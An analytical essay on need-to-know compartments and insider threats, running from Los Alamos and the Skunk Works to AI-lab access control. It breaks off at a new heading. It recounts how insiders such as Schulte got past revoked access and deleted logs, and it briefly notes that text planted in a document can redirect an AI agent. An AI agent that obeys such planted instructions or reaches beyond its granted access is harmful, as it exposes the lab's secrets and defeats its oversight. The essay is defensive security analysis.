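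The physics also supports him, although his claim that the plant would have blown up is probably too strong. A chain reaction in solution is more likely to kill people nearby with radiation than to destroy a building. In June 1958, enriched uranium solution collected in a drum at Y-12 and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to radiation. The staff knew about the danger by then, so understanding the hazard reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

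Preventing the original failure required someone who could see the work at both sites. A better procedure for requesting information would not have prevented it, because nobody at Oak Ridge knew enough to ask about water and nobody at Los Alamos had a reason to ask about storage.

### One outer wall or many inner ones

An outer wall lets people inside solve problems that nobody anticipated, but any one of those people can also betray most of the secrets. Inner walls work best where managers can specify in advance what one group must give another.

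A project with only an outer wall has to vet people much more carefully than one with inner compartments to protect its secrets equally well. Suppose 300 people work on a project and each has a 1 in 300 chance of being a spy who takes everything he can see. In one open space, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one of them is a spy and takes all the secrets. If managers divide the people and secrets equally into six sealed compartments, the expected loss is about 15 percent of the secrets. To match that without inner walls, the project would have to cut each person's chance of being a spy to about 1 in 1,800, a sixth of the original.

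The example assumes that the secrets are worth no more combined than separately and that compartments don't leak. Los Alamos admitted at least three spies, so wartime vetting evidently did not meet this standard.

The two arrangements also burden honest people differently. People inside a single wall may have to accept intrusive vetting, monitoring and limits on travel. Hawkins and colleagues noted that isolation at Los Alamos put off technical and administrative recruits more than scientists, who knew why the work mattered. People behind inner walls can live more normally, but they have to follow instructions they may not understand and trust that someone above them sees the whole problem.

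### Pretraining, post-training and data teams

An AI lab faces a similar choice with the three teams that usually build a language model. The data team collects and filters text. The pretraining team trains the model to predict that text, and the post-training team then trains it to be useful and to behave as intended.

The lab can start by logging, for a month, each question that someone can answer only with another team's code or records. Suppose it has 60 people in data, 90 in pretraining and 150 in post-training, and the log shows:

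| Teams involved | Questions in a month |
|---|---|
| Data and pretraining | 120 |
| Data and post-training | 50 |
| Pretraining and post-training | 10 |

In this invented lab, a wall around the post-training team would interrupt 60 questions, compared with 130 for pretraining and 170 for data. So data and pretraining should share a compartment, and post-training should have its own. That would halve the number of people who can read the pretraining code, from 300 to 150. A tool that lets post-training staff search the training text could answer many of their 50 data questions without showing them how the data team filters it.

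The log can't include questions that nobody knows to ask, which was also a problem at Oak Ridge. A few people should therefore regularly inspect the work on both sides, as Segrè did, although their accounts will need extra protection. A weekly talk open to all three teams could cover results and failures but leave out exact settings and release dates.

Teams should share some information across the wall without being asked. If the data team finds that the training text contains the answers to a standard test, it should tell the post-training team, which may otherwise mistake memorized answers for progress. It should also explain why the problem matters, so that the post-training team can recognize the next case itself.

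A lab that wants all three teams in one open space can reproduce little of Los Alamos's outer wall. It can't censor its researchers' mail or keep them on a mesa, and they can leave for a competitor next month. It can vet people more carefully and control which devices hold its code, but a technique short enough to memorize probably still needs an inner wall.

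## Small closed teams and the Skunk Works record

People who think secrecy doesn't have to slow research often cite the Skunk Works, the Lockheed division that built the U-2 spy plane and the first stealth fighter. Its staff worked behind blacked-out windows and often finished aircraft faster and more cheaply than ordinary defense programs did. The engineer Clarence "Kelly" Johnson founded it in 1943 and ran it until 1975. Most of what people admire about it comes from his 14 operating rules.

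### Johnson's rules

Nicolai (1997), in *Skunk Works Lessons Learned*, a Skunk Works engineer's paper for a NATO symposium, lists the rules and explains the reason for each. They fall into five groups:

| Subject | Rules | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 1, 7, 8, 9 | One manager with almost complete control; a contractor that picks its own suppliers, avoids duplicate inspections and flight-tests its own aircraft |
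| Paperwork and money | 4, 5, 6, 10, 11 | Simple drawings, few reports, a monthly cost review, specifications agreed before the contract, and payments on time |
| People | 2, 3, 14 | Small offices on both sides, very few staff, and pay that doesn't depend on how many people someone supervises |
| Trust | 12 | Daily contact between contractor and customer |
| Secrecy | 13 | Strict control over outsiders' access |

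Only rule 13 is plainly about secrecy, and Nicolai justified even that one as "a cost avoidance measure" that a manager should apply even if nobody demands security. Rule 3 was meant to prevent bureaucracy, though it sounds like need-to-know. It limits the number of people with any connection to the project to between 10 and 25 percent of the usual, which leaves fewer people to hold meetings and ask for reports.

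Johnson's own security measures were informal. According to Dean's book excerpt *Kelly Johnson, Skunk Works And The Days When America Did The Biggest Things* (2026), Johnson thought that stamping a document secret encouraged people to read it, so he left his documents unmarked and destroyed most of them when a program ended.

The customer's representatives worked closely with the team. On the U-2, Johnson dealt with one CIA official, Richard Bissell, who could settle a question in a phone call. The team's monthly progress reports were about five pages long. Bissell thought the Air Force would have wanted inch-thick reports and approval from several offices for each design change.

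### The aircraft

The first Skunk Works project was the XP-80, the prototype of an early American jet fighter. Johnson's team designed and built it in 143 days, seven fewer than the customer allowed, according to Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works Legacy*. The formal contract arrived four months after work began.

Johnson started work on the U-2 in December 1954 with 25 engineers, or 23 by his own account in Time. The CIA agreed to pay $22.5 million for 20 aircraft, according to the National Security Archive (2013). Lockheed built them for just under $19 million, including its profit, according to the CIA's declassified history, as quoted by India TV.

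The Skunk Works developed the SR-71 Blackbird from the A-12, a fast spy plane it had built for the CIA (unrelated to the Navy's canceled A-12 attack aircraft). The A-12 first flew in 1962, and the SR-71, a larger version for the Air Force, first flew in 1964.

Ben Rich succeeded Johnson and led the stealth work. Rich's 1994 memoir, *Skunk Works*, describes Have Blue, a pair of small experimental aircraft, and the F-117 fighter that followed. Have Blue had at most 340 Lockheed staff. The F-117 had 2,500 during development and 4,000 during production, though its management team was 20 to 30 people, according to Nicolai.

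| Aircraft | Planned first flight | Actual first flight | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 | August 1955 | August 1955 | About $3.5 million below the contract |
| A-12 | 1961 | April 1962 | More than double the original $96.6 million |
| Have Blue | December 1977 | December 1977 | $30 million to $34 million, against an estimate of $28 million |
| F-117 | July 1980 | June 1981 | Lockheed lost about $6 million on the first five aircraft, under a $350 million contract |

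The Skunk Works record is good, especially for such unusual aircraft, but the two most ambitious were late. Both Have Blue prototypes also crashed, although the second had nearly finished its tests.

The Skunk Works had failures too. Between 1969 and 1971 the Air Force sent its D-21 drone on four missions over China, and none of them returned usable photographs. DarkStar, an unmanned reconnaissance aircraft, crashed on its second flight in 1996, and the Pentagon canceled it in 1999.

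### What Rich thought security cost

Rich estimated that classifying a program raises a manufacturer's costs by up to 25 percent. If the full 25 percent applied to Have Blue, security would account for about $6 million of the $30 million program.

Rich did not explain how he arrived at the figure, and it may not come from Lockheed's accounts. When the Air Force put Have Blue under special access rules in 1976, Johnson warned him that security would raise his costs by 25 percent and ruin his efficiency. Rich may have repeated that number years later. He was also arguing for fewer restrictions, so he had a reason to choose a high figure.

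Have Blue allows a rough check, because Johnson estimated its cost at $28 million before the new rules arrived. Rich called that estimate almost exactly right and put the actual cost at $30 million. The test pilot, Bill Park, remembered $34 million, which may include about $3 million of equipment that the Air Force supplied. By these figures, the program cost 7 to 21 percent more than Johnson expected, and security was only one possible reason.

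Rich gave no overall figure for lost time, but he described where it went:

- The full background investigation took about nine months. The Air Force eventually required it only for the few technicians who had to know how visible the aircraft was on radar.
- Nobody could be alone in a room with a blueprint. If one machinist went to the toilet, his colleague had to lock the blueprint away until he came back.
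- On the F-117, new workers without clearances assembled harmless-looking parts in remote buildings. Staff removed the aircraft serial numbers from their drawings, then renumbered the parts when they reached the main assembly line.

The F-117 was 11 months late. Its program manager, Alan Brown, blamed technical problems such as a tailpipe that kept cracking. Rich also blamed shortages of materials and skilled workers. It isn't possible to say how much of the delay came from security.

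Much of this expense came from government rules that a private company could avoid, such as sending documents by a courier with the case handcuffed to his wrist. But the estimate covers only the manufacturer's bills and leaves out any ideas that engineers missed.

### The projects people remember

The Skunk Works argument for small closed teams usually rests on four or five famous aircraft. According to Rich's memorial essay *Clarence Leonard (Kelly) Johnson*, Johnson alone had a leading role in designing more than forty. Many of those were ordinary Lockheed aircraft, so forty is too many to use in judging the Skunk Works' record, but five is clearly too few.

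Secrecy makes the selection bias worse. The Pentagon eventually showed the F-117 to the public because it worked and because pilots had to train in it. A secret project that failed early may stay classified, so outsiders never count it. Published lists can also mislead. In 1997 Nicolai named DarkStar among the Skunk Works' most significant achievements, a year after it crashed.

A fair test would compare secret programs with similar open ones. Rich supplies part of that comparison but doesn't draw the conclusion. In 1958 the Skunk Works built the first JetStar, a business jet that was not secret, in eight months with 55 engineers. A decade later it worked on the S-3, a Navy submarine hunter with the same speed and altitude requirements, which took 27 months. Six people attended the JetStar's design review, and the Navy sent 300 to the S-3's. The S-3 was more complex, so the Navy's habits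 don't explain the whole difference, but the JetStar shows that the Skunk Works could be fast without secrecy.

Secret programs elsewhere have often been slow and expensive. Northrop's B-2 was at least as secret as the F-117, used related technology and was built for the same customer. It cost more than $2 billion per aircraft, including development, partly because the government bought only 21 of a planned 132.

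In the RAND study *Application of F-117 Acquisition Strategy to Other Programs*, Smith, Shulman and Leonard (1996) examined the claim that secret programs are a better way to buy weapons. They doubted that other programs could reproduce the F-117's circumstances, and thought most should not try. They recommended copying two features: giving the program office more authority and setting very few performance requirements. The F-117's contract had only three firm requirements, for radar visibility, bombing accuracy and range. Neither feature requires secrecy, but Smith and colleagues warned that both require a lot of trust between the government and the contractor.

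Johnson seems to have agreed that the method mattered more than the secrecy. "What the Skunk Works does is secret. How it does it is not," he wrote in a passage quoted in *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works*. He complained that people had very rarely followed the formula.

### Open inside and dependent on outsiders

Secrecy at the Skunk Works was mostly meant to keep information from outsiders, and people inside worked closely together. On Have Blue, designers spent at least a third of the day on the shop floor, and shop workers went up to the design room to argue about drawings. The specialists in weight, structure and flight testing sat next to each other. When the machinists went on strike in 1977, 35 managers and engineers finished the first aircraft, which they could do only because they understood each other's work.

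Openness is easier in a small group. A team of 25 engineers has 300 possible pairs, so everyone can talk to everyone, while the 340 people on Have Blue had more than 57,000. On the F-117, Rich had to hire strangers and hide the aircraft from them, and most did not know they were building a fighter. According to Dean, some workers on the earlier U-2 also did not know everything about the project, so the openness never covered everyone.

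The stealth work began with a paper published in Moscow, in which the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to calculate the radar energy that the edges of a shape reflect. The US Air Force translated it years later, and in 1975 Denys Overholser, a Skunk Works mathematician, found the useful part near the end of its forty pages.

Overholser realized that he could divide an aircraft into thousands of flat triangles and add up the radar reflections calculated for each one. Computers at the time could not do this for curved surfaces, which is why the F-117 is made of flat panels. He and a retired colleague, Bill Schroeder, wrote the software in five weeks. Need-to-know rules might have allowed Overholser to read the paper, since radar was his job. But nobody could have sent it to him as the answer to his problem, because nobody else had noticed what it contained.

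The team also borrowed heavily from the rest of the industry. Have Blue used a flight computer from the F-16 fighter, a navigation system from the B-52 bomber and engines that the Air Force obtained through the Navy. Only the flight control system was specially designed. Rich estimated that a prototype like this would normally cost three or four times as much. Lockheed's main plant lent specialists when it could spare them, and General Electric solved a problem with the F-117's tailpipe.

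Secrecy nearly kept the Skunk Works out of stealth. In 1975 DARPA invited five companies to compete to design a stealthy aircraft. It left out Lockheed because few people at the Pentagon knew the company had already built aircraft that were hard to see on radar. A Skunk Works employee heard about the competition from a friend in the Air Force, and Johnson had to ask the CIA for permission to show DARPA the Blackbird's test results. In 1955 the Air Force had asked contractors for an aircraft almost identical to the U-2, because the office responsible didn't know the CIA was already buying one.

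### Secrecy as protection from overseers

Secrecy did help in one way, by reducing bureaucracy. President Eisenhower gave the U-2 to the CIA partly to keep it away from the Defense Department's bureaucracy. The CIA paid for it from funds with almost no outside oversight, according to Unredacted's *The Secret History of the U-2* (2013), and Bissell mailed an early check for $1.25 million to Johnson's home.

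General Larry Welch, who later became Air Force chief of staff, described the same benefit on the stealth program. Only five people at his headquarters had access, and he met the Pentagon's research chief once a month to get decisions. Because the program was so highly classified, he said, "the bureaucracy was cut out." If that was the main benefit, an organization could get much of it without secrecy by requiring fewer approvals from a team.

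The protection also weakened as the F-117 program grew. After an audit found classified documents missing, the government cut Lockheed's progress payments by 30 percent until Rich improved his records. By the end he had nearly forty auditors in the plant and had doubled his administrative staff.

Less oversight also had drawbacks for the workers. Some worried that the new radar-absorbing materials were toxic, but Rich would not publicly reveal what was in them. He asked the federal workplace safety agency for an inspector with a high security clearance, who found about 7,000 violations and imposed $2 million in fines. Rich thought many were petty, such as a missing label on a bottle of alcohol, but he admitted that the old buildings had poor ventilation and possibly unsafe asbestos. An outsider might have noticed these problems sooner.

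### Apple's phone and OpenAI's o1

Apple restricted information within the first iPhone project more strictly than Johnson had in his. Scott Forstall, who led the software, testified in 2012 that he could recruit anyone inside Apple but nobody from outside, and could not tell candidates what they would be working on. His team took over a floor of a building and put badge readers on the doors. Fred Vogelstein reported in Wired in 2008 that Apple separated the hardware and software teams, giving hardware engineers fake software and software engineers circuit boards in wooden boxes. Only about 30 senior people had seen the finished phone before its announcement in January 2007.

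This worked partly because engineers can specify the boundary between a phone's hardware and software. It also helped that the software team could base the phone's operating system on the Mac's. The secret project still affected other teams. In April 2007 Apple postponed the next version of the Mac operating system by about four months, saying it had moved engineers and testers to the iPhone.

The iPhone is also an example chosen because it succeeded. Apple was just as secretive about its attempt to build a car, which it abandoned in 2024 after about ten years and, according to press reports, more than $10 billion.

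OpenAI's tented o1 project is closer to the work of other AI labs. It produced a successful model, which OpenAI previewed in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on several tests of reasoning, and published a description of its method. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the same core ideas. Tenting can prevent copying but not independent discovery, so it probably gave OpenAI only months of exclusivity. OpenAI might have had most of those months anyway, because a rival would still have had to do the work.

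### Closed teams on a shared cluster

An AI lab can easily adopt most of Johnson's rules. It can put one person in charge of a project, let that person choose a small staff, and set two or three firm goals. It can also bring in someone from the group that will use the result, much as Bissell represented the CIA. Without such a person, the lab may repeat what happened with the F-117, when commanders in the 1991 Gulf War had plenty of technical data about the plane but little idea how it would perform in combat.

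The shared cluster is a bigger difference. Johnson controlled his own hangars, but a closed AI team usually competes with other teams for GPUs. Rich had a similar problem during the aerospace boom around 1980, when he had to plead with suppliers for small orders of aluminum. A closed team should have a fixed allocation of computing from the start, because its manager can't argue for more in a meeting where nobody else knows what the project is.

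The shared code base is harder to handle. Suppose a closed team makes a private copy of the training code, and the rest of the lab makes 40 changes a week to the original. After six months the copy is more than 1,000 changes behind. The team can spend time merging them or keep working with old bugs, and any bug it fixes in its own copy remains in everyone else's.

Have Blue suggests that it is better to keep only the new part private. The team would put its new method in a closed repository and use the shared code for everything else. It would fix bugs in the shared code so that everyone benefits, after someone checks that the fix doesn't reveal the method. This works for a method that plugs into the training system at a few points. If the idea changes how the data, the model and the cluster software work together, the private part will grow until it is nearly a separate code base.

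Closed teams should also have an end date. Johnson asked his first U-2 engineers to commit for 18 months, and Rich wanted officials to review every secret program every two years and either declassify or cancel it. Two years between reviews is too long for an AI technique that competitors may find within months. A lab could review a compartment each quarter and open it to other researchers once a rival has published the method or the lab has released a product that reveals it.

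## Controlling the administrators and tools that reach every compartment

A closed project depends on people who are not on its access list. Someone outside the team runs the server that holds its code, backs up the files each night, and resets researchers' passwords. These jobs require privileged accounts, which can read or change data across many compartments, so an organization has to trust its administrators even if it decides perfectly who needs to know each secret.

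### How an administrator gets past an access list

When a researcher opens a project folder, the file server checks whether she is on a list. Somebody has to be able to edit that list, and other administrators can reach the same data without touching it:

| Account | Ordinary use | Way around a compartment |
|---|---|---|
| Directory administrator | Adds staff to access lists | Adds himself to a closed project |
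| Help desk | Resets passwords | Resets a member's password and signs in as her |
| Backup operator | Copies files in case a disk fails | Keeps a copy for himself |
| Server administrator | Runs many virtual servers on one machine | Copies a whole server, or returns it to an earlier state |
| Log administrator | Clears old records to save space | Deletes the evidence of any of these |

Suppose a lab has 20 closed projects with 12 members each, and 40 administrators who can reach all 20. Each account has a 1 percent chance per year that an intruder or a disloyal owner uses it to take everything it can open. On average, the lab would lose 2.4 projects a year through the 240 researchers' accounts and 8 through the administrators' accounts, so a seventh of the accounts would be responsible for 77 percent of the loss. Cutting the number of administrators to four would reduce the total loss from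 10.4 projects a year to 3.2, a much larger gain than the lab could get by dividing its researchers more finely. The administrators' real share of the loss is probably higher, because spies prefer to target them.

Technical staff can have this kind of access without being called administrators. In 2019 federal prosecutors accused Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who helped keep Twitter running, of looking up the data of more than 6,000 users for Saudi officials, which his job did not require. He had left for Saudi Arabia before he was charged. A jury convicted a colleague who managed media partnerships over the same scheme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent*.

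### Edward Snowden and the National Security Agency

Edward Snowden, a contractor who maintained computers at the National Security Agency's site in Hawaii, began copying files in bulk in July 2012, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor Edward Snowden* (2016). He used ordinary programs that download files automatically, and he searched colleagues' personal network drives with his administrator privileges.

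The committee said Snowden took about 1.5 million documents, most of them about military and intelligence programs unrelated to Americans' privacy. That is a government estimate, and James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said in 2014 that Snowden seemed to have taken less than officials first thought. The committee was hostile to Snowden, and the journalist Barton Gellman, who had received documents from Snowden, disputed several of its claims about his life.

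The agency had no limit on how much one administrator could copy alone, and no alarm for when he copied a lot. Officials told NPR in 2013 that his job included moving sensitive documents from a shared part of the agency's internal website to a safer place, so the copying looked like work. Reuters reported that year that the Hawaii site had not yet installed newer software for detecting such activity, partly because its network was too slow.

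According to the committee, several co-workers also gave Snowden their credentials when he asked, and he used them to open files that his own account could not. Snowden has denied stealing passwords or tricking colleagues. If the committee is right, the borrowed credentials got him past the compartments, and the logs would have recorded his colleagues' names instead of his.

### Joshua Schulte and the CIA's hacking tools

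Joshua Schulte wrote software for the CIA unit that builds hacking tools, and he had administered some of its servers. After he fell out with a colleague, managers removed some of his privileges. In April 2016, prosecutors said, he used a key that still worked on the machine that hosted those servers. He reset one server to a saved state from a few days earlier, when his old access was still valid. He copied backup files, reversed the reset about an hour later and deleted logs.

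The CIA's WikiLeaks Task Force examined the loss in a 2017 report. It estimated that an employee, whom the report does not name, had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The agency's records could not narrow that range. The task force called day-to-day security "woefully lax". The unit had not divided most of its sensitive tools into compartments, its users shared administrator passwords, and it had no effective controls on removable drives.

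The server also lacked proper monitoring, so the CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017. The task force wrote that if a foreign government had received the files and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known. A jury convicted Schulte in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years for this and other crimes.

Managers had removed Schulte's visible access to the servers but had not changed the key to the layer beneath them. To revoke an administrator's access properly, someone has to list every system that could restore it, including backups.

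### Jack Teixeira and the Air National Guard

Jack Teixeira was a junior airman who maintained computers for an intelligence unit in Massachusetts. He had a Top Secret clearance because anyone who repairs such a network might see what is on it. He used that access to read intelligence reports, including some on the war in Ukraine, and from 2022 he posted their contents on Discord, a chat service. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year sentence.

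The Air Force inspector general's 2023 report found that supervisors had caught Jack Teixeira viewing or taking notes on intelligence several times. They told him to stop but did not tell security officials everything they knew, in some cases because they feared the officials would overreact. He sometimes worked alone at night, and nobody controlled or reviewed what staff printed.

The inspector general also criticized the unit for giving computer staff weekly intelligence briefings to explain why the network mattered. The briefings revealed more than this required and made it harder for anyone to question what a technician was reading. The managers' motives were reasonable, since Feynman's technicians at Los Alamos worked much faster once they knew what their numbers meant. But a technician can learn that soldiers depend on a network without reading the day's intelligence reports.

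Unlike Snowden, Teixeira needed no special technical privileges to read the documents. His unit did not separate the job of maintaining a system from access to its contents.

### Newer cases

Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a division of the defense contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, having sold at least eight of the company's tools to a Russian broker over about three years. TechCrunch reported, citing court documents and former colleagues, that he had unrestricted access to the secure network, including its logs. While he was selling the tools, he oversaw the company's investigation into a leak.

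A general manager rarely needs to read every log. But organizations tend to grant that access by rank, which need-to-know rules are supposed to prevent, and colleagues find it awkward to refuse the boss.

In May 2025 the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist in the part of the Defense Intelligence Agency that looks for disloyal insiders. Prosecutors accused him of copying classified information onto notepaper by hand and trying to pass it to a foreign government. Software that flags large downloads would not detect handwritten copying, which is fast enough to take something as short as a one-line equation.

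### What the NSA promised and what inspectors found

After Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told Congress that the agency had about 1,000 system administrators. He promised a two-person rule for their work. That August he said the agency would cut their number by about 90 percent and automate most of what they did.

Three years later the Defense Department's inspector general audited seven of the agency's measures on privileged access and published the results in *The National Security Agency Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure the Net Initiatives* (2016). The agency had at least partly carried out four of them, including requiring people to enter data centers and machine rooms in pairs and administrators to give a second proof of identity when they sign in. But inspectors found that staff had not consistently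 secured server racks, and that the agency had not extended the second proof of identity to every high-risk user.

The other three measures had failed. The agency had not effectively reduced the number of privileged users or the number of people authorized to move data on removable drives, and it had not fully installed software to monitor privileged users. According to the New York Times, the agency also could not document how many privileged users it had started with, so nobody could have confirmed a 90 percent cut.

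Just before the inspector general issued that audit, FBI agents arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked at the NSA until 2015. Investigators seized about 50 terabytes of data, some of it classified, that he had kept at home. He had been taking material for about twenty years, so much of the theft came before the reforms, but the new controls apparently did not expose him.

An organization can avoid the counting problem cheaply by having someone outside the computer department count every account that can reach more than one compartment, both before it announces any cut and each quarter afterward. The count should include accounts used by programs, which often outnumber those used by people.

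### Two-person approval

Under two-person approval, an administrator proposes a sensitive action and the system carries it out only after a second person agrees. A disloyal administrator acting alone, or an intruder with one stolen password, can then do much less.

The second administrator who must approve an action may not check it. Administrators know each other, and refusing a colleague's routine request feels like an accusation. Suppose a thief is one of a lab's 40 administrators, and 10 of his 39 colleagues approve anything. If he can choose his approver, he will choose one of those ten. If the system picks a colleague at random, there is about a 74 percent chance that it picks someone who reads the request. Random selection takes no extra work, but it helps only if the approver understands the action, and a long script can hide one harmful line.

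The delay also costs money. If a training run on 10,000 GPUs fails at 3 a.m. and the second administrator takes half an hour to answer, the lab wastes about $10,000 of computing at $2 per GPU-hour. After enough of these losses, managers will create an emergency account that needs no approval, and that account becomes the lab's most valuable target for attackers. Someone who was not on shift should review every use of it the next day.

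### Time-limited privileges

An administrator can also start each day with no special privileges, request them for a task and lose them automatically afterward. If she needs them for four hours a week, an intruder with her password won't have them for the other 164 hours unless he can make the request himself. OpenAI's AccessManager sets time limits on access.

Time limits on privileges protect much less against a disloyal administrator, who can wait for a real fault or invent one. Schulte needed only about an hour, and an administrator keeps any copied files after the privileges expire. A limit on the size of copies helps more. A technician repairing one server has no reason to copy a hundred gigabytes from it, so the system could stop the copy and require a second approval.

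### Separate encryption keys

If the lab encrypts each compartment with its own key, only people or computers with that key can decrypt the data, so a backup operator without it can copy the disks but not read them. RAND's fourth level of protection for insights calls for separating compartments with encryption this way. Used properly, this is the strongest of the remedies, because it prevents storage administrators from reading the data instead of trusting them not to.

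Researchers still have to decrypt the data to use it. While a model trains, its code and weights are readable in the memory of thousands of machines, where anyone who controls the operating system may be able to copy them. Some newer processors can keep memory encrypted while a program runs, which reduces this risk but requires the lab to trust the chip and its configuration.

If one team keeps all 20 keys, that team can reach every compartment. The lab can split each key so that two people from different departments must combine their parts, but then one resignation or lost device can lock a project out of its own work. Separate keys also fit poorly with a monorepo, where every project needs the shared code.

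### Logs that administrators can't alter

Each system can copy every log entry, as it is written, to a server that its own administrators can't access. A different team, reporting to a different manager, should run that server.

To make later changes to the log detectable, the system gives each entry a short code, called a hash, calculated from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. If someone deletes entry 500, the hash stored with entry 501 no longer matches, and neither do any that follow. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash after the deletion, so the system regularly sends the latest hash to someone outside, such as an auditor, whose copy would not match the altered log.

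The technique can't recover events that nobody logged. An administrator may be able to turn off logging before misusing their access, so an alarm should go off when a system suddenly stops producing log entries. Logs also reveal sensitive information, such as which researchers work on which secret project, so the people who read them need vetting too.

The more common weakness is that nobody reviews the logs. The FBI logged Hanssen's searches for his own name but did not review them. OpenAI president Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the company now has AI models assess almost all of its security alerts before a person sees them. This could make it practical to examine every log entry, but he gives no figure for how many real problems the models miss. He also wrote that OpenAI wants a disaster to be possible only if several independent controls fail at once, which is a sound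 test for all four remedies. For example, two approvers are not very independent if they share an office and a boss.

### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineering lead at OpenAI. Prosecutors say that on September 28 he plugged a recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, into the back of a television in an executive conference room, where staff found it on September 30. He had no authority to enter the room, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*.

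Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on the accusations. The October 27 indictment charges him with intercepting conversations but not with economic espionage or stealing trade secrets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). Much of the early coverage described a foreign spying operation. In November a judge released him on a $1 million bond and said "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

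Prosecutors had told the court the week before that they knew of no evidence that he had stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At the bail hearing, they said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer, Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reported. Possessing such material does not prove theft, especially for someone whose job involved it. His lawyers have described him as an overly curious tinkerer, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*.

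The searches he allegedly made matter more for setting access rules than the recorder does. The complaint says he asked an internal productivity tool about building addresses and about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. A court filing also described searches for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. According to Antena 3, the Financial Times reported that he asked Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, similar questions about a September 9 visit by Saudi officials, including any related Slack messages.

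Nothing in the reported filings suggests that he used the tool to see a document he couldn't have opened himself. OpenAI said after the arrest that it had no sign of improper access to weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). But an assistant can combine facts that are harmless on their own, such as a calendar entry and a room's capacity, into an answer that can show which room will hold an important meeting.

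Labs usually compartmentalize research but leave schedules open, because people need them to arrange meetings. A lab could hide visitors' names and senior executives' travel plans from most staff without much inconvenience. Internal searches also leave records that investigators can use. But prosecutors say Alfozan used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build the recorder, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, and an employer would not normally have records of such an account.

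### Assistants with too much access

An assistant that answers questions about a company's documents needs a way to find them. The simplest design gives it one account that can read everything, which it uses to build a searchable index in advance. Anyone who can ask the assistant a question can then, in effect, read every compartment.

Computer scientists call this a confused deputy, after a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. In his example, a program that translated code had permission to write to a company's billing file because it recorded its own use there. A user who didn't have that permission asked the program to save some output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. The program used its own permission to save the output there, overwriting the bills.

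The remedy is to make the assistant use the permissions of the person asking. When a researcher types a question, the system should:

1. confirm who she is;
2. search only the documents she could open herself at that moment;
3. give the model those documents and nothing else;
4. record the question, the documents and the answer under her name.

The system has to check permissions for every question. If it checked them only when it built the index last week, a person who left a project yesterday could still get answers about it. The assistant should also give the same answer whether or not a closed document exists, because "you don't have access to that" confirms that it does.

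Even with this design, the index's administrators can read every compartment, because the index holds a copy of each. If a company also trains a model on its internal documents, the model combines them all in one set of weights, and there is no reliable way to hide one project from a particular user. Such a model is safe only for people allowed to read everything in its training data.

In a shared chat channel, the assistant should use only information that everyone in the channel may see, or reply privately to the person who asked. Otherwise, if a project member asks a question in a channel with 30 people, two of whom are not on the project's list, an answer based on her permissions would reveal project information to those two.

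An assistant limited to the asker's permissions can still reveal too much if those permissions were too broad from the start. Many companies have files that anyone can open but nobody finds. The size of OpenAI's monorepo may have protected it in the same way before AI agents could search it. A person reading 500 lines an hour would need about ten working years to read a code base of 10 million lines, while a program reading 10,000 lines a minute would finish in about 17 hours. A lab should therefore review what each account can open before it gives staff an assistant, because staff will then be able to find files they previously overlooked.

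The tools also need regular security reviews because they change. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified the tools without anyone checking the changes for security problems. OpenAI said it now conducts regular reviews. An internal assistant needs such reviews more than most tools, because a small change to its search code can expose every compartment.

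### Agents that act for a person

An agent can edit files, run programs and change settings as well as answer questions. Brockman described asking a publicly available OpenAI model to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes. When he told it to fix them, it opened his hosting service's control panel in his browser and changed the security settings, which took about an hour.

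The agent did useful work while holding his full powers as the site's owner. On a personal website this is a reasonable risk. In a lab, an administrator who hands an agent her whole account gives it access to every compartment, and the agent works faster than anyone can watch. Anyone who can plant misleading text in a document the agent reads may be able to redirect it. Agents also sometimes misbehave without outside interference, so the lab should limit what each one can reach.

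An agent's permissions should therefore never exceed those of the person using it, and under the principle of least privilege they should usually be much narrower. An agent fixing one failing test doesn't need the researcher's Slack messages, even though she can open them. Few people will choose permissions by hand for each task, so the lab has to set narrow defaults and let staff add permissions temporarily.

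Agents that look for security problems are the hardest to restrict. Brockman recommends giving them approved access to code, system settings and technical documents so that they can find accounts with excessive privileges. An agent that does this across a whole lab reads more widely than almost any employee, and its list of weak points would be very useful to a thief. He suggests starting with a read-only scan of a single repository, with a person making each decision. A lab with closed projects could keep those limits permanently, run a separate agent inside each compartment, and send the central security team only each problem and the name of the person who must fix it.

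## Keeping outside review and dissent possible

Need-to-know rules keep out critics as well as thieves, because neither group needs the information for a current task. A critic may be a cost analyst who would spot an overrun, or a researcher who would see that a safety claim is wrong. An organization therefore has to give such people access deliberately.

### The Navy's A-12

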